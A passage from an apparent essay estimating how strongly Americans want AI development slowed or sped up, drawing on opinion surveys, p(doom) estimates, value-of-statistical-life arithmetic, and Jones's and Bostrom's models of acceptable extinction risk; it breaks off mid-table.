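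The correlation was only 0.66 even for how often people had used AI in the past month, which is a question about their own behaviour. Opinions about AI's effect on the country were thus nearly as stable as people's reports of using it. Some of the change in answers must also be real, since both AI and the news about it moved quickly in those months.

Opinion on data centres was less settled. Strong opposition rose from 31% in the spring to 44% in the summer. Because nearly the same people answered both times, at least about three in ten of the summer's strong opponents had not been strong opponents in the spring. A recent view can still be intense, but it is less clear that someone who formed it within four months would give up much to act on it.

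### What people fear

Annenberg also asked about AI's effects on particular areas of life. The table gives the share expecting a very negative or very positive effect in eight of them.

| Area | Very negative | Very positive | Very negative, heavy users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 45% | 2% | 39% |
| Children's safety online | 40% | 4% | 30% |
| Employment and jobs | 32% | 4% | 26% |
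| Environment | 31% | 3% | 28% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 28% | 4% | 26% |
| Mental health | 25% | 4% | 22% |
| Household utility costs | 22% | 4% | 19% |
| The economy | 16% | 5% | 13% |

(The last three rows come from the spring wave and the others from the summer.)

Privacy comes first in the table, but the table may not rank what people care about most. Nearly four in ten heavy users expect AI to be very bad for privacy (last column), yet they still use it many times a month. They may consider the harm serious, but not serious enough to give up a useful tool. They may also think that quitting on their own would change nothing, in which case they could be willing to make sacrifices for a slower pace that applied to everyone.

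Jobs are a clearer case of a large personal stake, but for fewer people. In the spring, 10% of adults were very worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI, which is about one in seven of those working. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 41% of employed people were at least somewhat worried. When Toscano and Stone asked voters about a shorter period of two years, 47% weren't worried at all. Many of those who expect AI to be very bad for employment must therefore be thinking mainly of other people's jobs. Even so, the 10% who are very worried about their own work outnumber those who tell pollsters that AI is developing too slowly. If most of them want AI slowed, then that side includes a sizeable group with a year's income or more at stake.

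Utility bills matter less than the arguments over data centres might suggest. In the Annenberg survey, 22% expected a very negative effect on household utility costs, and 26% weren't sure what to expect. Concern about resources is growing, though. Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, searched the reasons that thousands of Americans gave for supporting or opposing AI between April 2024 and May 2026. The odds that a reason mentioned water or electricity rose more than sixfold each year. Expectations for the environment differ more by age than those for any other area in the table. About half of adults under 30 expect AI to be very bad for the environment, compared with 16% of those aged 65 and over.

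People who distrust AI companies are more likely to want AI slowed, and Bullock and colleagues' analysis suggests that fear of harm accounts for much of this link. Among people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in government and in AI itself, those one standard deviation more trusting of AI companies supported slowing AI by 0.27 standard deviations less. After the researchers also accounted for how harmful people thought AI would be, the figure fell to 0.14, and for support for bans the effect disappeared. Perceived harm was a far stronger predictor, at 0.49 for slowing and 0.59 for bans. A single survey can't show whether distrust of the companies leads people to expect harm or fear of AI leads them to distrust whoever makes it.

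People seldom had extinction in mind when they thought of harm from AI. In the same survey, agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction averaged 3.86, slightly below neutral, while agreement that AI may harm future generations averaged 5.07. But answers about extinction varied more than answers about any other harm, so a minority may well feel strongly about it.

### What moves people to act

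Expecting harm is different from doing something about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make people more likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. The lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

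Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. The order held fairly well across groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put existential risk fourth. The researchers take extinction seriously themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want those messages to do badly, but they wrote the messages and had argued beforehand that talk of extinction fails to mobilise people. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could greatly lower a theme's result. One about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real did this to the mental health theme.

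The method also doesn't measure intensity. Someone furious about AI and someone who barely thinks about it both make 15 pairs of choices, and both count equally, so the test identifies the reasons that persuade most widely. A theme can come last on average and still matter enormously to 2% of people, who could change mean willingness to pay substantially. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the remedy, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

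In October and November 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in Germany, Italy and the United States and gave them a chance to act through three real Change.org petitions (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). One called for policies to promote automation and AI, another for policies to protect workers from them, and the third for both. Some respondents first read a fictional politician's statement about technology. Among the 3,304 who read none, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and the protective petition attracted 17%, the combined one 16% and the promotional one 12%.

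Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the combined petition, 36% the protective one and 12% the promotional one. Supporters of protection outnumbered supporters of promotion by about three to two in stated intentions and by three to one among signers. This is some evidence that people who want restraint feel more strongly, though the comparison is rough because the intentions come from one group and the signatures from the whole sample. The combined petition drew the most signatures, so the signers weren't mostly people with the most one-sided views.

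Opinions in this experiment also shifted easily. Reading the pessimistic statement raised the share wanting intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and reading the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. When the researchers surveyed some of the respondents again about two months later, both effects had disappeared.

### Objections that no benefit would offset

Some people may object to AI in a way that no benefit could offset. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by de Mello and colleagues, reports surveys of representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. These were art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions, according to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% of people opposed it outright. Most of these opponents said they would not change their minds however much good an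 application did or however little harm, as one of the researchers explains on the blog Speak and Regret.

If "most" means just over half, these unconditional opponents made up at least 3% of the sample for the most accepted use and at least 22% for the least accepted. Even 3% is about the share of adults who firmly want faster AI.

People who would refuse any compensation for a change they dislike are hard to include in an average. Willingness to accept (WTA), the least someone would take as compensation for the change, has no upper limit, so one such person would make the mean WTA infinite. The amount they would pay to stop AI, however, can't exceed what they own.

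Their behaviour suggests that their conviction is less absolute than their answers imply. De Mello and colleagues invited participants back 75 or 573 days later for a task in which using AI would sometimes have been to their advantage. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42% less. That is a large effect after a year and a half, but it is a difference of degree, and many of them evidently still used AI when it helped. Someone can also object to AI romance on principle and want AI to cure diseases as fast as possible.

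Some supporters of AI development also see it in moral terms. Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* reports a poll of 1,000 people in early 2025, in which 36% placed AI on the immoral half of a seven-point scale and 25% on the moral half. Eight percent called it extremely immoral and 5% extremely moral, so about a fifth of each side chose its extreme (22% and 20%). Toscano and Stone showed voters an unattributed quotation from the investor Marc Andreessen that calls developing AI "a moral obligation" to ourselves and our children. Of these voters, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed. Agreeing with a quotation doesn't require strong conviction, but these results suggest that some supporters hold their view on principle and not only out of self-interest.

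### Willingness to take risks

Temperament may explain part of the difference in feeling. Since April 2024, Jones has surveyed 11 new people a day through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 Americans had said how far they agreed with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", which Jones scored from −3 to +3, and had rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Each extra point of willingness went with about 0.2 points more support for AI, so people at opposite ends of the risk scale differed by about two points on average. The link was slightly stronger in the later data, but this could be due to chance.

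This fits the idea that cautious people give more weight to AI's possible harms and bold people to its possible benefits. But caution alone doesn't seem to produce strong opposition, since even the people least willing to take risks were close to neutral on average. Something else, such as a threatened job or a moral conviction, must make people strongly opposed.

Average support in Jones's survey was still positive in the spring of 2026. It was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30. According to Jones, support rose until April 2025 and has fallen since. In a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe that Jones cites, supporters of developing AI outnumbered opponents by 41% to 22%. Positive support doesn't conflict with the polls on pace, since many people who want AI developed more slowly don't oppose it. People who take paid online surveys are also probably more comfortable with technology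 than the average adult.

### Is a strong answer a strong preference about pace?

The question about data centres shows the largest gap between the two ends of the scale, but it is also the question least related to the pace of AI. Opposition to a local data centre rose by about 12 percentage points between spring and summer, while neither the share expecting AI to harm the country nor the share wanting more regulation changed by more than sampling error. The rise therefore did not come from a general turn against AI. Heavy users were evenly split on AI's effect on the country, but 41% strongly opposed a local data centre and 7% strongly supported one.

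Many opponents of a local data centre might be satisfied if the company built it somewhere else. They could be willing to pay a lot to keep it out of their own town even if they would pay nothing to slow AI. But if every town refuses, AI slows down whatever the motive, so local ballot measures can affect the pace of development.

Expectations about AI's effect on the country are also an imperfect guide to preferences about its pace. Of the people who expected a very positive effect, 43% told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 53% said it had done about the right amount. That leaves about 4% who thought it had done too much or weren't sure. AI enthusiasts therefore rarely want fewer rules, and many may be content with today's pace.

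Another problem is that respondents decide for themselves what "strongly" means. One might choose it out of mild irritation, and another only after making large personal sacrifices for the cause. People may also hold strong views on issues that aren't a priority for them. When Trippenbach and colleagues' foundation surveyed five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

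The direction of the skew can depend on how much more a strong answer counts than a mild one. Suppose a mild answer counts as 1 and a strong one as *k*, with opposition negative and "neither" zero. In the spring, the median adult was neutral about a local data centre, and the mean was below the median for any positive *k*, so the skew ran towards opposition. By the summer, opposition had grown enough to move the median to −1, or mild opposition, so the mean was below it only if *k* was more than about 2.4.

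The same method gives a threshold of about 3.8 for the 2023 question on a six-month pause, if people who gave no opinion count as zero. For AI's effect on the country, the median adult expected equal amounts of good and bad, so the mean is on the negative side of the median for any value of *k*. Thresholds of 2.4 and 3.8 don't seem high, since someone who strongly opposes something could easily care four times as much as someone who somewhat opposes it.

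These comparisons assume that "strongly" reflects the same intensity on both sides. The 5% who strongly support a local data centre would offset the 44% who strongly oppose one if each supporter cared about nine times as much as each opponent. An answer scale can't rule that out, because a person who would pay $10 and a person who would pay $100,000 tick the same box. We also can't learn much from an ordinary sample about the few people who care most. If one adult in a thousand cares a thousand times as much as everyone else, that group contributes about as much to the mean as the rest of the population combined, but a panel the size of Annenberg's would include only one or two of them.

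## How much do people who expect catastrophe want AI slowed?

People who think AI may kill everyone are the most obvious candidates for a small group that cares a thousand times as much as everyone else about the pace of AI, since avoiding even a modest chance of extinction should in theory be worth a large part of what a person owns. But most Americans who say extinction is likely don't count AI among their main political concerns, and some people who think the danger is high build AI for a living.

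### The long tail of p(doom)

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe. In large surveys, many people answer close to zero and a minority give very high figures, so the mean is well above the median.

The best-known estimates of catastrophic risk from AI come from a 2023 survey of people who had published in leading AI outlets. Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk adds that in a separate forecasting tournament,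 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and specialists gave estimates that differed about tenfold.

The American public gave higher figures in the same year. Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank, asked 2,407 adults to estimate the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%.

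| Who answered | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, caused by losing control of AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same as the first, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, as one of several adding up to 100% | 5% | 9% |
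| US adults, June 2023 | Extinction by 2100 | 15% | 26% |

These figures are out of date, since AI can do far more than in 2023. Newer expert surveys use somewhat different questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. But their examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

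### How the question changes the answer

In April 2023, Elsey and Moss asked Americans to rate the likelihood of extinction from AI on a verbal scale (*US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 2023). They estimated that 9% of adults thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50 years. "Not at all likely" was the most common answer, and Rethink Priorities later put its share at 66%. Seven weeks after the first survey, the same think tank asked for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100. Only 13% of people answered exactly zero, and half answered 15% or more. The later deadline must explain some of the difference. The rest probably comes from people who would choose "not at all likely" on a verbal scale but write 1% or 10% when asked for a number.

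Some people may answer 50% because they have no idea, which can inflate the mean. If a tenth of respondents did so, they would contribute five percentage points to the mean but hardly move the median. Making people divide 100% among several outcomes seems to prevent some of this, as the researchers' mean fell to 9% when they also had to assign probabilities to good and neutral futures.

Even experts give inconsistent estimates of the risk. Researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median probability of 10%, twice the median that other researchers gave for extinction from AI in general. The narrower outcome can't be more likely, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, but naming a cause apparently makes the outcome easier to imagine.

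People are also more likely to name AI as a cause of human extinction when a survey lists it as an option. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked about 1,450 British adults to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. A year earlier, YouGov had let people choose from a list, and about 17% picked AI.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who came to hear Soares argue at Harvard that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The median estimate of p(doom) was in the 40–60% range before the talk and the 60–80% range an hour later. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The results show how quickly a newcomer's estimate can move, but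 they are weak evidence of the public's p(doom), because the audience chose to attend, respondents had to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and only one of the seven answer ranges lay below 5%.

Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that p(doom) figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. That is a good reason not to treat them as forecasts, but it matters less here, because how much a person would give up to slow AI depends on what they believe, even if they are wrong. A bigger problem is that many people don't seem to have a settled belief.

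### What a 1% risk of death is worth

The value of a statistical life (VSL) converts a belief about risk into a dollar amount. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. US agencies use about this figure to decide which safety rules are worth their cost.

The economist Charles Jones (not the Jones whose daily survey tracks support for AI) considers the risk of extinction in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). He points out that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000. This is more than a year's economic output per American, about $85,000. The sum is so large because avoiding the risk protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more.

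Jones then asks how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk. The model has one representative person with income *y*, who spends *x* on safety and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. Consumption gives satisfaction *u*(*c*). At the end of a period of about ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. Survivors enjoy future satisfaction *V*, which the person multiplies by a discount factor β, slightly below 1, because it comes later. The person chooses *x* to maximise

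u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV.

At the best choice, one more dollar of safety costs exactly as much satisfaction as it brings:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the future it protects. Now multiply both sides by *x*, divide them by *c* · *u*′(*c*), and write *s* for the share of income spent on safety. Since *x*/*c* equals *s*/(1 − *s*), the condition becomes

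s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(c · u′(c)).

The first factor, η, measures how well spending works, as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk itself, and the third is the value of a person's remaining life, expressed in years of consumption. Jones cautiously takes η as 0.01 and the risk as 1%. With average consumption of $56,000 a year, he values a $10 million life at about 180 years of consumption, also a cautious figure. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.018, so society should spend roughly 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk.

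That shortcut treats η as fixed, although the first dollars usually buy more safety than later ones. In the full model, Jones assumes that spending could never remove more than half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. The best share to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. It is 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and 29.5% if people also put a modest value on future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions and risks between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

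The best share of income to spend on reducing the risk rises more slowly than the risk itself. With the other values unchanged, Jones's equation gives about 33% of income for a risk of 5% and about 43% for a risk of 15%. Someone who puts the risk at 15%, fifteen times Jones's baseline, would spend less than three times the baseline share, because each further dollar buys less safety and is harder to give up.

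### From p(doom) to willingness to pay

Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks what to spend on making it safer. To find what a slower pace is worth to someone, we also need *r*, the share of the risk that they think slowing would remove. Their WTP for a slowdown is then roughly

VSL × p(doom) × r,

up to the limit of what they own. Suppose the person has $200,000 in savings and property. The table gives the most they would pay for a slower pace, which counts as negative in mean WTP.

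| p(doom) | Slowing removes 1% of the risk | 10% | 50% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 5% | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 (cap) | $200,000 (cap) |
| 15% | $15,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 (cap) | $200,000 (cap) |

Without the cap, the bottom right entry would be $1.5 million. The VSL comes from choices about small risks, where nobody has to spend everything they have, so it overstates what people could pay to avoid large ones.

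If slowing AI removes little of the risk, WTP rises in proportion to p(doom), and the long tail of high p(doom) estimates pulls the mean above the median. With *r* at 1%, Rethink Priorities' mean p(doom) of 26% corresponds to $26,000 per adult and the median of 15% to $15,000, so preferences are skewed towards slowing. If slowing removes all of the risk, everyone with $200,000 and a p(doom) above 2% reaches the cap. Differences in belief then hardly affect WTP, and the richest people would pay the most.

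If people on the slow side were willing to pay an average of $15,000 each, people on the fast side would have to be willing to pay an average of $120,000 each to offset that, based on AP-NORC's figures, or about $470,000 based on Pew's.

Spending on asteroid defence gives some reason to think people care less about extinction than the VSL implies. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compared that spending with Jones's sums. In 2022, NASA changed a harmless asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier estimates that the whole programme cut the risk of an asteroid wiping out the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. Among 340 million people, that prevents about 4,100 expected deaths. At a generous cost of $3 billion, the country paid about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a risk ten years away. If Americans valued protection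 from AI as their government values protection from asteroids, every uncapped figure in the table would be about ten times too high.

A government's budget isn't a good measure of what its citizens would pay. Chevalier cites a Pew survey in which 60% of adults put asteroid defence at the top of NASA's priorities and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. Perhaps people do consider extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or perhaps, as Chevalier also suggests, they find small probabilities hard to judge and don't press politicians to spend more.

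### Believing in extinction without ranking it

AI does not dominate politics, though it presumably would if many Americans expected to lose their lives to it and would give up six-figure sums to prevent that. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters on 29 May–3 June. Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

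This means only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two issues. The other 4% who ranked it there must have had another concern, such as jobs. Voters who expected extinction seem hardly more likely than others to rank AI in their top two. About 7% of them did, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and the figures are so rounded that the true difference could be zero.

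The Argument's headline overstates the case, though, in saying these voters "don't care". Salience measures how an issue ranks against others, so a voter who can't afford rent or insulin may put AI third and still give up a lot to have it slowed. The 27% figure is also sensitive to wording. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that when YouGov asked 1,770 adults in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, 53% answered somewhat or very likely. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

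The usual explanations for the gap have different implications for how much people really care. If a 40-year-old tells a pollster that AI has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe, and thinks slowing development would remove a tenth of that risk, then at face value they would be willing to pay up to $150,000 for a slower pace.

| Why they don't rank AI highly | WTP for a slowdown that works |
|---|---|
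| Shallow belief (when pressed, they think the risk is 1%) | $10,000 |
| Distance (they expect the catastrophe in 30 years) | about $28,000 |
| Powerlessness (they think nothing they do will slow AI) | $150,000 |
| Free-riding (they leave the effort to others) | $150,000 |

(The second row scales the VSL down to the ten years of life they would lose, as Jones does for nearer dates, and discounts it by 1% a year.)

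Shallow belief is the explanation that best fits the polling. People whose estimates depend on whether they answer in words or numbers, or on what they heard in the last hour, may not have held a firm estimate to begin with. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 58% of Americans supported making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but estimated that 68% worried about AI's negative effects at most "a little bit" in their daily lives.

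There is also support for the explanation that the danger seems distant. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that people who disagreed with that global priority often said AI was not yet a threat, though it might become one. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares the situation to abortion before 2022, when polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. If that is right, willingness to pay is low today but could rise many times over after a single accident.

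A sense of powerlessness would hide strong feeling, and the data from Bullock and colleagues contain a hint of such powerlessness. Among people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in AI and its makers, support for slowing AI was 0.23 standard deviations higher for those who scored one standard deviation higher on an index of trust in government. Two of the index's three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When the researchers used only the third question, about trust itself, the figure fell to 0.09. This suggests that people who doubt governments can slow AI are less inclined to ask them to, whatever they otherwise think of governments.

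Free-riding is a good explanation for why people don't donate or march. A slower pace would protect everyone, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Free-riding can't directly explain The Argument's result, because naming AI as a top issue in a poll takes no effort. At most, it explains why people don't bother to think the matter through. Chevalier finds free-riding among countries too. The United States and Europe pay for nearly all of the world's asteroid defence, and everyone else benefits.

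Shallow belief and distance probably explain most of the gap, so typical WTP is well below what people's answers imply at face value. It could still be large for the 2% who expect extinction and also rank AI near the top. If each of them would pay $200,000, they would add $4,000 per voter to the demand for slowing. They are about as numerous as the people who tell Pew that AI is advancing too slowly.

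### When fear of AI is a reason for speed

A high p(doom) raises the stakes, but which pace a person wants depends on *r*, how much they think slowing AI would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks that AI is inevitable and that slowing it would only postpone the same outcome has an *r* near zero, and would pay little for a slower pace even with a p(doom) of 90%. Someone who thinks slowing would *increase* the danger has a negative *r* and would prefer a faster pace. If two people both put the risk at 10%, but one believes a slowdown would cut it by a tenth and the other believes it would raise it by a tenth, their WTP for more speed is −$100,000 and +$100,000 respectively.

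Fear of rivals is the main reason for a negative *r*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Someone who thinks such coordination is hopeless may prefer that the most careful developer stay ahead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and his company builds some of the most capable AI. According to Shendruk, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote in September 2026 that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Such fears had led the writer to stay at the company, but a colleague with similar fears had resigned days earlier over how the leading companies were behaving.

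The same fear can also make rivals easier to restrain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that governments become more willing to accept a moratorium as they see uncontrolled AI as more harmful to themselves. On that view, *r* grows as more people worry.

There are also arguments for speed that don't involve rivals. Jones cites work by the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth may be best if humanity is passing through a dangerous period, because it would get through sooner. And many people who fear AI also expect a great deal from it. Among the researchers in the 2023 survey, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. (In another paper, Jones finds that large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer.)

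That survey shows that fear of catastrophe and a preference for slower AI can be only loosely connected. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the worry that rivals would pull ahead. About 35% chose a slower pace, including 4.8% who chose "much slower", and 38% chose a faster one, including 15.6% who chose "much faster". Yet 58% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If the same mix of people answered both questions, at least 23% saw that much danger and did not choose a slower pace.

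Researchers' views have probably shifted since then. In a new survey, more than half favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Its questions differ from earlier ones, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

Among the general public, fear of AI and a wish to slow it are more closely linked. Bullock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between perceived harm and support for slowing AI, but this must partly reflect ordinary fears, since only one of the four questions in their measure of risk is about extinction. Elsey and Moss looked at extinction separately and found that people who thought it more likely within 50 years were more inclined to support a pause on some kinds of AI research, even when their other views about AI were the same. Everyday worry depended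 less on views about extinction than on whether people expected AI to do more harm than good overall. Most Americans who fear AI apparently assume that slowing it would help, and few seem to want faster development because of the argument about rivals.

AI experts show a similar link. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 of them when humanity should build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists. Those who took the risk more seriously tended to want it later, one of the strongest correlations in the survey. The ten or so safety researchers who responded were far more worried than the rest, but most wanted such AI "eventually, but not soon" rather than "never". Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and those with strong views may have been the most likely to reply.

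## How much is speed worth to the ill, the old and life-extension advocates?

Someone with two years to live has less to lose from an AI catastrophe than a healthy person does, and may have far more to gain from a medical breakthrough. A treatment that arrives in three years would come too late for them, so a delay that others would barely notice could be fatal. If any ordinary people would give up nearly everything to get AI sooner, it is probably those with little time left.

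A weaker version of the argument applies to everyone who is old and to life-extension advocates. Aubrey de Grey, a leading advocate, argued in Cato Unbound's online debate *Eros and Thanatos* (2007) that ageing deprives more people of more healthy life than anything else does. He also complained of a "pro-aging trance", which suggests that most people did not share his view.

### How much extinction risk is a longer life worth?

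In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones works out how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. He shows that the answer depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

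In the simpler of Jones's two models, AI raises economic growth to a rate *g*, and each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using the AI until

v(c) = g/δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for another dollar. Suppose growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year, so g/δ is 10. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't use the AI at all.

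Jones's other model adds the possibility that AI makes people live longer. The extinction risk now comes all at once, when society adopts the AI, and the largest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U₀/U_AI,

where U₀ is total welfare without AI and U_AI is total welfare with it if everyone survives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the largest acceptable risk when AI raises growth to 10%, and when it makes consumption infinite straight away.

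| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, the satisfaction that consumption can bring is limited, so even infinite riches justify only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives have no such limit. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are "in the same units", since both change a person's chance of being alive.

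A rough calculation that ignores consumption gives almost the same answer. With 1% mortality and 1% discounting a year, a person's future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% risk of losing all 67 years cancels the gain. For a person of about 80, whose chance of dying each year is around 5%, the same calculation gives an acceptable risk of 42%.

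These figures are in the range of Americans' own estimates. The median adult in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey put the chance of extinction from AI at 15%. If γ is 2 or 3, that person should reject AI that only makes people richer but accept AI that doubles their lifespan.

Jones's model compares adopting AI with never adopting it, so it has little bearing on pace. Someone who would accept a 25% risk might still prefer to wait ten years if the risk would then be 5%. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to allow for a pause. A later correction to the code showed that pausing was best in some cases that the original results had missed.

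The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people see these differently and so might accept less risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason for seeing them differently. People with children can partly make up for their own mortality because the children they care about outlive them, but extinction would kill the children too.

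### The case for treating AI as surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make extinction from AI a serious academic subject, so his paper arguing for moving quickly surprised many readers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans, to "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary mortality, and about 170,000 people die each day.

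The paper considers only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom gives them 40 more years on average, which is global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. If superintelligence goes well, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately lengthens the average life compared with never launching it when

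(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If success would bring only 20 extra years, the limit is 33%.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as the coming year. When Bostrom instead discounts the future by 3% a year, the average person becomes much more cautious and their limit drops to about 44%, but the limit for someone with two years to live drops only to 94%.

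Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be a person's chance of dying each year now, m₁ the chance after a successful launch, p₀ the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Without discounting, the best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, but doesn't put numbers on this. The formula makes it possible to do so for age and health. The table assumes that safety work cuts the risk by 10% of its current level each year.

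| Remaining life expectancy | Lowest risk at which waiting helps | Best wait if the risk is 20% | Best wait if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 13% | 4 years | 12.7 years |
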